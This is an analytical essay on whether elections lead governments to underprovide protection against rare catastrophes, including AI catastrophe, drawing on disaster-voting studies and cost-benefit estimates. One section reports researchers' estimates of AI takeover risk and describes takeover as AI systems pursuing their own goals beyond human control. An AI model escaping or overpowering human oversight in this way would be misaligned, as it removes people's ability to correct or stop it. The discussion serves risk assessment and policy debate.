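# Why electoral incentives underprovide protection against low-probability catastrophic AI risks

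## What the claim says, step by step

Elected governments may do less to prevent rare disasters than their citizens would want. Political scientists and economists developed this argument for disasters such as floods and pandemics. People now also make it about artificial intelligence (AI), because many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists design a virus or by escaping human control. Governments can act beforehand by paying for safety research, requiring companies to test their models, or slowing the release of dangerous ones.

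The usual explanation for why a democracy would provide too little protection against catastrophe is that elections reward what voters can see and credit to somebody, and voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen. An explanation is needed because almost everyone would rather not die in a catastrophe, and the same people choose the government. A party that offered cheap and effective protection should therefore win votes, and rival parties should copy the offer.

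The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Protection against an AI catastrophe is worth more than it costs.
2. Voters give officials little electoral reward for preventing disasters.
3. Officials respond to electoral reward.
4. Safety measures for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have the same features that lead voters to overlook other kinds of prevention.
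5. So elected governments supply too little protection against an AI catastrophe.

### How elections could fail at prevention

Prevention is action before a disaster that makes it less likely or less harmful, and relief is help afterwards. An official's electoral reward for either is the change in votes that the policy causes, not its popularity in polls. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that she favours safety tests for AI but choose her candidate based on the price of petrol, in which case the tests don't affect her vote.

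Much of the argument rests on retrospective voting, in which people vote for or against incumbents according to how things went while they held office. For example, a mayor may lose votes because the snow ploughs came late. Voters can do this without studying policy, and it works fairly well for snow ploughing, but prevention is harder to judge this way. Suppose one governor repairs the levees, another neglects them, and no flood comes during either one's term. Residents of both states see the same outcome, but the careful governor had to find money for the repairs, so people who judge by results may even prefer the careless one. Formal models show that fully rational voters can make much the same choice.

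Elections can improve government in two ways. The accountability effect is the change in officials' behaviour that comes from wanting another term, as when a governor inspects the levees because she fears losing votes. The selection effect comes from who stays in office, as when voters keep a conscientious governor, who would have inspected the levees anyway, and remove a lazy one. Premise 3, that officials respond to electoral reward, concerns the accountability effect. If selection works well, the argument is much weaker, because conscientious officials will protect people even when it wins them no votes. But voters have to recognise such officials, and four years without a flood give them little evidence of which governors are conscientious.

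Protection from catastrophe is also a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. A levee, for example, protects the house of a man who refused to contribute. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, presents this economic explanation for neglect alongside the political one. Markets supply too little protection because everyone has a reason to free-ride on the efforts of others. The textbook remedy is taxation, which makes everyone pay. According to the argument about elections, this remedy also fails, because leaders gain no votes by spending money now against a disaster fifty years away and so leave it to their successors.

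Countries free-ride on each other's safety research, which causes a shortfall that has nothing to do with elections. American research would also protect Canadians, for example, so a government that counts only its own citizens will fund less of it than the world needs, however attentive its voters are. It is therefore better to define underprovision more narrowly, as less protection than would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test for the people now alive in the country.

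### How much protection would be enough

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley hold that a democracy cannot act on this argument, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule cuts in risk, and most voters would refuse. The paper instead uses the method that United States agencies already apply to transport and environmental rules.

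The method starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. American agencies infer this mainly from wages in dangerous jobs. If workers want an extra $700 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 such workers together receive $7 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

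Shulman and Thornley apply it to a bundle of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the bundle would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. A global catastrophe, by their definition, kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. The sum then goes as follows:

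- Risk removed for each American: 0.1 points × 5/9, or about 0.055 points.
- Expected American lives saved: 0.055% of 330 million, or 181,500.
- Value at $7 million a life: about $1.27 trillion.
- Value after ten years' discounting at 7% a year: about $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion.

Roughly 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those leaves a benefit of $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Several of Shulman and Thornley's choices weaken the case for their conclusion. They use the lowest value of a life in the official range and the highest official discount rate, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end.

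The cut in risk is another matter. Changing that one number, and leaving the rest alone, gives these results:

| Cut in the decade's risk | Expected American lives saved | Discounted value | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 907,500 | $3,230 billion | $8.10 |
| 0.1 points | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.05 points | 90,750 | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| 0.01 points | 18,150 | $65 billion | $0.20 |

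The bundle breaks even if it reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think the reduction is closer to 0.5 points, but they support even 0.1 with a thought experiment rather than a measurement. They ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that match the present evidence, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That seems a low bar, but whether the measures meet it is a judgement, and a reader who thinks the figure is one in ten thousand would conclude that the bundle doesn't break even.

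AI measures also account for only a small part of this bundle, up to $10 billion, and most of the money goes to biological defences. The bundle could therefore pass the test even if the AI measures were useless. But under the same assumptions, $10 billion is well spent on AI if it lowers the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

AI has no record of catastrophes, so nobody can use observed frequencies to argue for protecting against them. For ordinary natural disasters, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra could estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness returned about $15. Pandemics as damaging as Covid-19 arrive about once a century, and Shulman and Thornley argue that reducing the risk of those alone would justify the biological part of their bundle.

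In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He gives no weight to future generations and values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. How much a country should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the risk is 1% over the coming decade, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. At a risk of 0.5% it is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending.

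Jones then let the uncertain quantities vary across 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. So the premise that protection is worth its cost holds under a wide range of assumptions, but not under every reasonable one.

Jones also takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Slowing development would also delay AI's benefits, and in earlier work Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking. So a government could accept every figure above, fund safety research generously, and still be right to refuse a pause.

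### Objections to the sums

Some critics reject the exercise because nobody can put a probability on an event without precedent, a problem decision theorists call deep uncertainty. Phillips-Robins cites the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think that attaching probabilities to catastrophic pandemics or to human subjection by robots misleads everyone, and that people can only tell stories about such things. He replies that officials can't avoid the judgment, because a government that does nothing about AI is betting that the risk is too small to matter, whether or not it writes down a number. He is right that officials must choose, but having to choose doesn't make them better informed. A minister may have no good reason to prefer 1% to 0.1%, even though in Jones's model the higher figure justifies spending a sixth of the economy and the lower one justifies spending nothing.

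Expected-loss calculations can also fail when outcomes are extreme. In a fat-tailed distribution, very large events are much more common than in a bell curve; pandemic death tolls follow this pattern. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail is fat enough, under certain assumptions the expected loss becomes infinite, and society should give up almost everything to avoid it. Economists can cap the loss, but then the answer depends on where they put the cap. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid this problem because they count a fixed number of Americans and assign each a fixed value.

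A related worry, called fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss ends up outweighing every ordinary good. Phillips-Robins takes an example from the judge and scholar Richard Posner. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and if extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might have justified banning them. Phillips-Robins recommends more suspicion as the claimed benefit grows, and wants agencies to support any such calculation with a plausible argument in words. The worry applies mainly to arguments that count trillions of future people. Safety regulators usually measure risk in units of 1 in 10,000, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 is not minute by their standards.

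In *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck object to evaluating catastrophes one at a time. They show that a society facing five possible catastrophes, each worth averting when considered alone, may do best to avert only three. Big projects reduce what people have left to consume, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They also accept that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works for projects that are few and small relative to the economy. The objection therefore has little force against Shulman and Thornley's bundle, which at $40 billion a year comes to less than 0.2% of American GDP. It does apply to Jones's 15.8%, because a country that spent on that scale against AI could not do the same for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

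Most of these objections therefore do not defeat the argument for spending some billions on AI safety, but justifying several per cent of GDP depends on a probability that nobody can check.

### Whether the probability is low

The phrase "low-probability" fits some estimates much better than others. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 10% over a century, and Shulman and Thornley's view is close to his. Jones cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. However, Shulman and Thornley point out that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted the answers implausibly far.

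In the autumn of 2026, several insiders gave much shorter horizons. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that the estimate covers ten years, and that Hubinger considers current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

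Paul Christiano, who formerly headed the United States government's AI Safety Institute, went further. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the danger over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down (transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports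 that Christiano changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said that he spoke as a private citizen.

Other prominent people think this is wrong, and some think it is absurd. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about that outcome. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but insists that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of AI-driven extinction on everyone else, and he sees its source as a reason for doubt.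 But skeptics can have commercial interests too, and LeCun now has his own AI company.

These estimates are not all for the same event, so they can't be averaged into one probability. A takeover might leave many people alive, while Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone, and several of the estimates depend on what governments and companies do next. The argument about elections depends most on how the estimates compare with the length of a term in office. If the risk is spread evenly over time, Ord's 10% over a century comes to about 0.4% in a four-year term, and Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to about 4%. Christiano's 50% falls entirely within one term.

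The argument requires that voters treat the risk as remote, whatever its true size, or that the chance of catastrophe within a single term is small, or both. Both conditions usually hold for floods and earthquakes, so they are easy to confuse, but with AI one can hold without the other. If Christiano is right and most voters ignore him, safety measures will win few votes, as the argument predicts. But an official who believes him has a strong private reason to act, because the disaster would probably come while she was still in office. If instead Ord is right and voters are very alarmed, officials will want the public to see them acting on AI. But most terms will pass without a catastrophe to test what they did, so a measure that only looks protective may win as many votes as one that works.

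## How voters responded to disaster relief and disaster preparedness

The main evidence that voters do not reward prevention comes from American presidential elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared each county's vote with the federal money it had received for disaster relief and for preparedness, which included flood control, earthquake planning and firefighter training. Relief spending increased the vote for the president's party, but they detected no increase from preparedness spending, even though it prevented far more damage than it cost.

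### Comparing counties

The data cover 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, Healy and Malhotra added up the disaster money that a county had received in the preceding three years. Washington spent much more on relief, an average of $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, against $195 million for preparedness. They then estimated this equation:

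Vote(c, t) = a + County(c) + Year(t) + b₁ × Damage(c, t) + b₂ × Relief(c, t) + b₃ × Preparedness(c, t) + b₄ × Vote(c, t−1) + error(c, t)

Vote(c, t) is the percentage of the vote in county c that went to the president's party in election t, and Vote(c, t−1) is that party's percentage four years earlier. The County term, a fixed effect, accounts for whatever stays the same about a county, such as its position on a hurricane coast. The Year term accounts for whatever affected the whole country at one election, such as a recession. In effect, the equation compares a county with itself at other elections, after allowing for the national swing. If relief wins votes, the president's party should do unusually well in counties that have just received unusually large sums, and b₂ will be positive.

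The equation uses the logarithm of spending, ln(dollars per person + 1), because a few counties receive enormous amounts. It therefore measures roughly proportional increases, so going from $10 to $20 per person counts about as much as going from $20 to $40.

In the fuller of Healy and Malhotra's two main regressions, which also controls for preparedness spending in the previous election cycle, the coefficient on relief was 0.454. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gains 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising relief by 1% across the country costs about $122 million over a four-year term and brings in about 4,500 votes, or about $27,000 of public money per vote.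 Adding controls for income, race and spending in neighbouring counties barely changed these results.

### What a dollar of preparedness was worth

Healy and Malhotra ran a second regression, with disaster damage as the outcome, to find out whether preparedness works. If it didn't, voters would be right to ignore it. They estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1% costs $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore avoids about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Relief spending had no significant effect on later damage.

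A flood wall lasts longer than four years, so the full return is higher. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the interest rate is 4% a year and that the protection wears out at 6% a year, a figure they took from research on factory equipment. Over four years these compound to 17% and 26%, so each cycle's benefit is worth 1/(1.17 × 1.26), or about 68%, of the one before. Starting with the first cycle after the money is spent, the benefits in today's money are $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, which add up to about $15.

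The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, additional projects will return less if officials fund the most urgent ones first. The estimate is also imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $3 to $27 for the total return. But the damage figures count only property and crops, so they leave out the value of any lives saved. Even at $3, the average project returned about three times its cost.

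According to Healy and Malhotra, the federal government spent $1.59 per person on preparedness and $34.50 on relief in the three years before the 2000 election. They estimate that another dollar per person for preparedness would have cost $291 million and, at the average return, produced a net gain of about $4 billion, though the gain from the last of those dollars would probably have been smaller than from the first.

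### How firmly the data rule out a reward for preparedness

A coefficient close to zero can mean that voters didn't respond, or that the data are too limited to show whether they did. The 95% confidence interval for preparedness runs from about −0.34 to +0.07. Even at the top of that range, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party only about 0.12 points, compared with 0.77 for the same increase in relief. So voters very probably rewarded an increase in preparedness spending less than the same proportional increase in relief.

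The comparison looks different per dollar, because the government spent so little on preparedness. At 2000 levels, an extra dollar per person would have raised relief spending by 3% but preparedness spending by 63%. In the study's equation, the extra dollar of relief gains about 0.013 points. The extra dollar of preparedness gains about 0.022 points if the true coefficient is at the top of its interval, but loses votes if the central estimate is right. This is a rough calculation from national averages, but it shows that the data don't rule out a dollar of preparedness winning as many votes as a dollar of relief. A president deciding how to spend another $300 million would care about votes per dollar, and the study is much less conclusive about that than its headline result suggests.

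Preparedness spending was also rare. In 65% of county-elections, the county had received none during the three years. Nobody can infer from these data how voters would treat a president who spent $50 per person on flood walls, because hardly any voters had experienced spending on that scale.

### Why voters might ignore preparedness

Healy and Malhotra discuss five possible reasons. They could test some of them better than others.

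Voters may fail to reward preparedness spending because they credit the wrong president, since a levee begun under one may be finished under another. To check this, the study looked separately at projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which made up about 45% of preparedness spending. It found no significant reward for these projects either. However, one of its two estimates is consistent with a coefficient as high as 0.21, more than half the size of the relief coefficient in the same regression. Also, even when a project is finished within one term, voters may not see its value until a flood comes years later.

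Voters may also be shortsighted, but forgetfulness does not seem to explain the pattern. If voters remembered only the last few months, relief paid just before the election should win more votes than relief paid earlier, but relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over three years. This test provides little evidence about whether voters discount future benefits, the kind of shortsightedness that would matter most for prevention. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because voters seem unwilling to pay before a disaster, though Sean Gailmard and John Patty have since argued that rational voters could behave the same way.

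Perhaps most people never hear about preparedness. Larger projects should be easier to notice, yet Healy and Malhotra found no size above which voters began to respond. However, they had no measure of news coverage, and election returns don't measure what voters knew. Few people may well have noticed a programme that cost $1.59 a head over three years. Voters who didn't know about a levee haven't rejected it, and they might reward the next one if they were told about it.

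A fourth explanation is that voters know how much relief money they received but cannot see how much worse a flood would have been without the levee. Healy and Malhotra did not test this.

The fifth, and the one they examined most closely, is that relief often goes to individuals while preparedness usually benefits a whole community. They divided each kind of spending accordingly. Compensation for a farmer's lost crops is a direct payment, for example, and a grant to a town for clearing debris is collective relief. The coefficient on direct relief was 0.519, or 0.522 when the equation also included collective spending. The second version gives four estimates:

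| Kind of spending | Coefficient | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.522 | 0.129 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Collective relief | −0.051 | 0.160 | −0.36 to 0.26 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.130 | 0.514 | −1.14 to 0.88 |
| Collective preparedness | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.27 to 0.07 |

Only direct relief clearly won votes. Collective relief did no better than collective preparedness, even though it came after the disaster, when everyone could see the need for it. So voters rewarded direct relief at least partly because its benefits were private, not only because it came after the disaster.

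To separate the two, one would need to know how people respond when the government pays them individually to prepare, for instance by giving a family money to raise its house above the flood line. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the estimate for this group is nearly useless. Its interval runs from a heavy penalty to a reward larger than the one for direct relief. Healy and Malhotra warn against strong statements here, but they also write that voters "appear not to value preparedness spending under any circumstances", which is broader than the data support. The data show that voters rewarded money paid directly to people, and that nearly all such money was relief.

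### Whether relief caused the votes

If presidents send relief to places that already support them, relief and votes will be correlated even if relief changes nobody's vote. Healy and Malhotra found some evidence that presidents do this. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of their previous vote that went to the president's party. The researchers found no such pattern for preparedness, as one would expect if presidents thought preparedness won no votes.

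Other researchers they cite give larger estimates of political influence. Garrett and Sobel attributed nearly half of Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) relief payments to politics rather than need. Chen found that relief after Florida's 2004 hurricanes won George W. Bush one vote for about every $7,000 spent in Republican precincts but none in Democratic ones. In that case, sending money to Republican areas was also the cheapest way to win votes.

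The county fixed effects and the previous vote remove much of this problem because they account for a county's usual loyalties. They would not help if presidents favoured counties that were moving towards them for some other reason. *Voter Response to Natural Disaster Aid* (2014), a paper on Mexico, avoids this problem. The Mexican government paid drought relief when rainfall at local weather stations crossed a threshold set in advance. Places just on either side of the threshold had almost the same weather, but only those on one side received money, and politicians couldn't choose which. Voters still rewarded the president's party for the payments.

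In Germany, too, the weather largely determined who got help. The river Elbe flooded in August 2002, about a month before a federal election that many people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and created a €7.1 billion relief fund. Victims could get €500 each immediately, and many had received money by election day. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the 29 affected electoral districts with the other 270. Between 1998 and 2002, the Social Democrats lost about 3 percentage points in the unaffected districts and gained about 4 in the affected ones, so the flood and the response to it raised the party's vote share in the affected districts by about 7 points.

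That inference depends on the two groups otherwise moving together. They did so between 1994 and 1998, and polls in July 2002 showed the Social Democrats about equally popular in both. The gap opened in August, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have appeared in the same month and along the same rivers. But the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from money, because soldiers also stabilised dams in the same districts and ministers visited them.

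About a quarter of the gain, 2 percentage points, remained in the 2005 election. By 2009 it was no longer distinguishable from zero after adjusting for other changes in the districts. The relief cost about €61,300 per vote gained in 2002, or €48,600 per vote when the 2005 gains are included. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard this as an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, because the help was unusually generous, visible and close to the election. Their result is evidence against the idea that voters forget everything within a year. But even this gratitude had faded after seven years, and decades may pass before a levee faces the flood it was built for.

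### Voters also notice what officials try to do

Gasper and Reeves found in *Make It Rain?* that voters respond to more than the money they receive. If they responded only to money, preparedness would have little hope of winning them over. Under American law, a governor must ask for federal disaster aid, and the president alone decides whether to declare a disaster and release the aid. Gasper and Reeves studied elections for governor from 1970 to 2006 and for president from 1972 to 2004, looking at disaster declarations and refusals in the six months before each vote.

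| Event before the election | Governor's vote | President's party's vote |
|---|---|---|
| President declares a disaster | +4.0 points | +0.5 points |
| President refuses the governor's request | +2.7 points | −0.9 points |

In the second row, the president refused the request and no aid followed, but voters seem to have rewarded the governor for asking and punished the president for refusing. This suggests that voters, or the journalists and politicians they listen to, can tell who was responsible for a decision even when no money is paid out. Local newspapers reported refusals angrily, and the president's opponents readily supplied quotes.

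These numbers warrant caution. Refusals were recorded for whole states, so there were far fewer separate events than the thousands of county results suggest. In an appendix, Gasper and Reeves also report that governors who stood in presidential election years lost votes after a declaration. Healy and Malhotra found no significant reward to governors for federal relief or preparedness spending. Declarations are more public than spending, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but their disagreement leaves it unclear how much governors gain.

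If the finding about refusals is right, it weakens the view that voters care only about private benefits, but it doesn't show that they would notice prevention. A refusal has a visible victim and somebody to blame, and it comes after a disaster that has already made the news. Gasper and Reeves conclude that politicians may have less reason to invest in limiting damage, because incumbents lose votes after bad weather but a disaster declaration usually wins them more votes than they lost.

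Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, found that Indian voters also punish the ruling party for bad weather, but that fewer do so if the government responds vigorously. Voters there seem to consider only rainfall and relief in the year before an election, and governments appear to give more relief in election years. Healy and Malhotra looked for the same short memory in the United States and did not find it.

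More recent work largely agrees about relief and damage. In *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences*, Choi, Noy and Sedai found that severe disasters significantly reduced the vote for the president's party in American presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. Healy and Malhotra had earlier found the same for economic damage from tornadoes in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, though they argue that this does not show that voters are irrational. *The Politics of Disaster Relief*, a review of dozens of studies, concludes that citizens reward relief and punish slow responses regardless of how well prepared the government was.

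None of these later election studies estimated how voters reward preparedness spending. Researchers in several countries, using different methods, have found that relief wins votes. The finding that preparedness spending wins no votes depends much more on one American dataset, which included very little of that spending.

### What officials did with these incentives

US disaster relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Greater damage explains only part of the increase, because relief also rose from 11 cents to 59 cents per dollar of damage. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents per dollar of relief, or to 1 cent excluding grants to fire departments, most of which were a response to terrorism.

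These trends are consistent with a government that responds to voters. Officials in FEMA's Oakland office gave Healy and Malhotra a similar account, saying that after the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on the government's failure to help victims, and the agency shifted its attention to relief. But the trends alone don't prove that elections were the cause, because officials who cared about victims but had no fear of losing office might also have improved relief after those disasters.

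Relief spending did not always protect the governing party from electoral losses. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the bungled rescue, which dominated the news, rather than the money that came later.

### Cases where prevention was popular

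Governments do sometimes spend heavily on prevention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States invested a great deal in airport security, perhaps more than it should have. Passengers see airport security every time they fly, and Healy and Malhotra think this visibility explains why the government didn't neglect it as it neglects preparedness for natural disasters.

A disaster elsewhere can also make people willing to pay for protection. Experts had called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, with little result. Katrina struck that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour. The measure passed even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, although most of the work would protect people elsewhere. Voters therefore do not always prefer private payments to public goods. However,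 they were voting on the measure itself, which is easier than taking levees into account when choosing between candidates who also differ on taxes and abortion.

The effect of Katrina may not have lasted. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The first question allowed two answers, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. After the 2021 floods in Germany, voters seem to have wanted relief more than policies against climate change, according to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* on The Journal of Politics Blog. The post describes a study based on monthly surveys of more than 600,000 people in total.

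The most encouraging American example is Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s. FEMA chose 57 communities, gave each one $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness, and involved local businesses and leaders in planning how to spend it. The change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in these counties than in others. If the programme caused that difference, it was a very cheap way to win votes, with a larger effect than raising relief from $1 to $10 a head. But FEMA did not choose the communities at random, and Healy and Malhotra could not rule out that other differences between them and the rest of the country explained the result. They treat it as a hint that governments can make preparedness visible if they try. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day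 an earthquake struck the Seattle area. The programme later got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that much of the responsibility for preventing disasters is moving from Washington back to states and cities, and that most Americans in a survey favoured prevention. Evidence from presidential elections may be a poor guide to what governors and mayors will do with that responsibility. If Gasper and Reeves are right, voters hold governors more directly responsible for a disaster than they do presidents, and a governor may be able to point to a particular flood wall in a particular town. Governors also have more to gain from relief, because a disaster declaration appears to help them electorally about eight times as much as it helps the president, and the federal government pays for much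 of the aid that follows.

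## Whether voters want prevention when they are asked

Election returns show which policies changed votes but not what voters wanted. Premise 2, that prevention brings officials little electoral reward, is only about votes. Some scholars have gone further and inferred from Healy and Malhotra's null result that the public doesn't much want prevention.

The remedy for neglected prevention depends on whether voters want prevention. If they don't, a government that neglects it is following their preferences, and someone would have to change their minds. If they want it but don't vote on it, telling them which officials provided it might be enough.

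### What Americans told researchers

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports the fullest survey of what people want. The researchers questioned 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, and reminded them that spending much more might require higher taxes. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. When asked about spending on each separately, 29% wanted "much more" for prevention and 22% wanted much more for relief.

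Majorities of Trump voters, Republicans, people who distrust the federal government and people who see little need for experts also put prevention first. But only about half of each group wanted to spend more on it.

Covid-19 might have made prevention unusually popular in 2021. American cable channels covered the pandemic for 209 minutes a month that year, but for only 33 minutes a month in the first ten months of 2023. Between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who wanted more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 percentage points and the share who put prevention first fell by about 5, but prevention was still far ahead. In 2023 the researchers also asked some people only about natural disasters and others only about public health disasters. Both groups put prevention first, and the margin was somewhat larger for public health.

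People sometimes make up an opinion when a pollster asks for one. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues first asked people what came to mind about disaster spending, before mentioning prevention or relief. Prevention was brought up by 30% of people and relief by 33%. About 77% of those who had raised prevention themselves later put it first, compared with 65% of those who hadn't. So many people had already thought about prevention, but most of those who chose it had not mentioned it until the researchers did.

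The researchers also tried to argue people out of their views. Everyone read nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order, and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement with putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had so far read only the case for it, and 0.72 among people who had by then read both cases. For putting relief first, the corresponding averages were 0.61 and 0.55.

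Gilens and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that people hold these views firmly. But a score of 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so the average respondent agreed both that prevention should come before relief and that relief should come before prevention. Some people must have been agreeing with whatever they had just read. The gap between support for prevention and support for relief, which stayed at 17 to 19 points, is better evidence than the stability of either. The gap may partly reflect the quality of the arguments, since one of the ten reasons for relief was that severe disasters are unlikely to happen again soon.

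The last test comes closest to measuring electoral reward. Each respondent considered a governor running for a second term. The governor had either raised spending on prevention or relief, funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or had decided against it to avoid those costs. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for the governor, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| What the governor did | Average score |
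|---|---|
| Raised spending on prevention | 0.57 |
| Did not raise spending on prevention | 0.44 |
| Raised spending on relief | 0.48 |
| Did not raise spending on relief | 0.45 |

Gilens and colleagues estimate that voters rewarded prevention 3.3 times as much as relief. Raising prevention spending increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. The order is reversed in Healy and Malhotra's election data, where relief won votes but preparedness didn't.

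### Two readings of the same 48%

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. Among those who had read nothing about the merits of either, the median respondent gave preparedness 48%. Because the 95% confidence interval excludes 50%, Bechtel and Mannino conclude that the public wants less than half the money to go to preparedness, and they present their study as an inquiry into "mass opposition" to such investment. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same 48% as mass support.

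Gilens and colleagues disagree with Bechtel and Mannino about what to compare with the 48% that respondents gave to preparedness. By Bechtel and Mannino's own count, Washington spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the total. The 48% is slightly below an even split but about fifteen times the actual share. Actual spending is the right comparison for judging whether governments do less than voters want, so Gilens and colleagues have the better reading. Still, 48% is close to what people would answer if they had no opinion and split the money evenly. And if preparedness really saves many times its cost, a public that understood this would probably give it more than half.

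Bechtel and Mannino tested whether people lacked that information by telling a randomly chosen third of the sample that preparation strongly reduces damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group gave preparedness nearly $50 million, about $5 million more than the $44 million it received otherwise. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally. The effect is respectable for a few sentences, but the message was one-sided, the Katrina figure was extreme, and people still gave half the money to relief.

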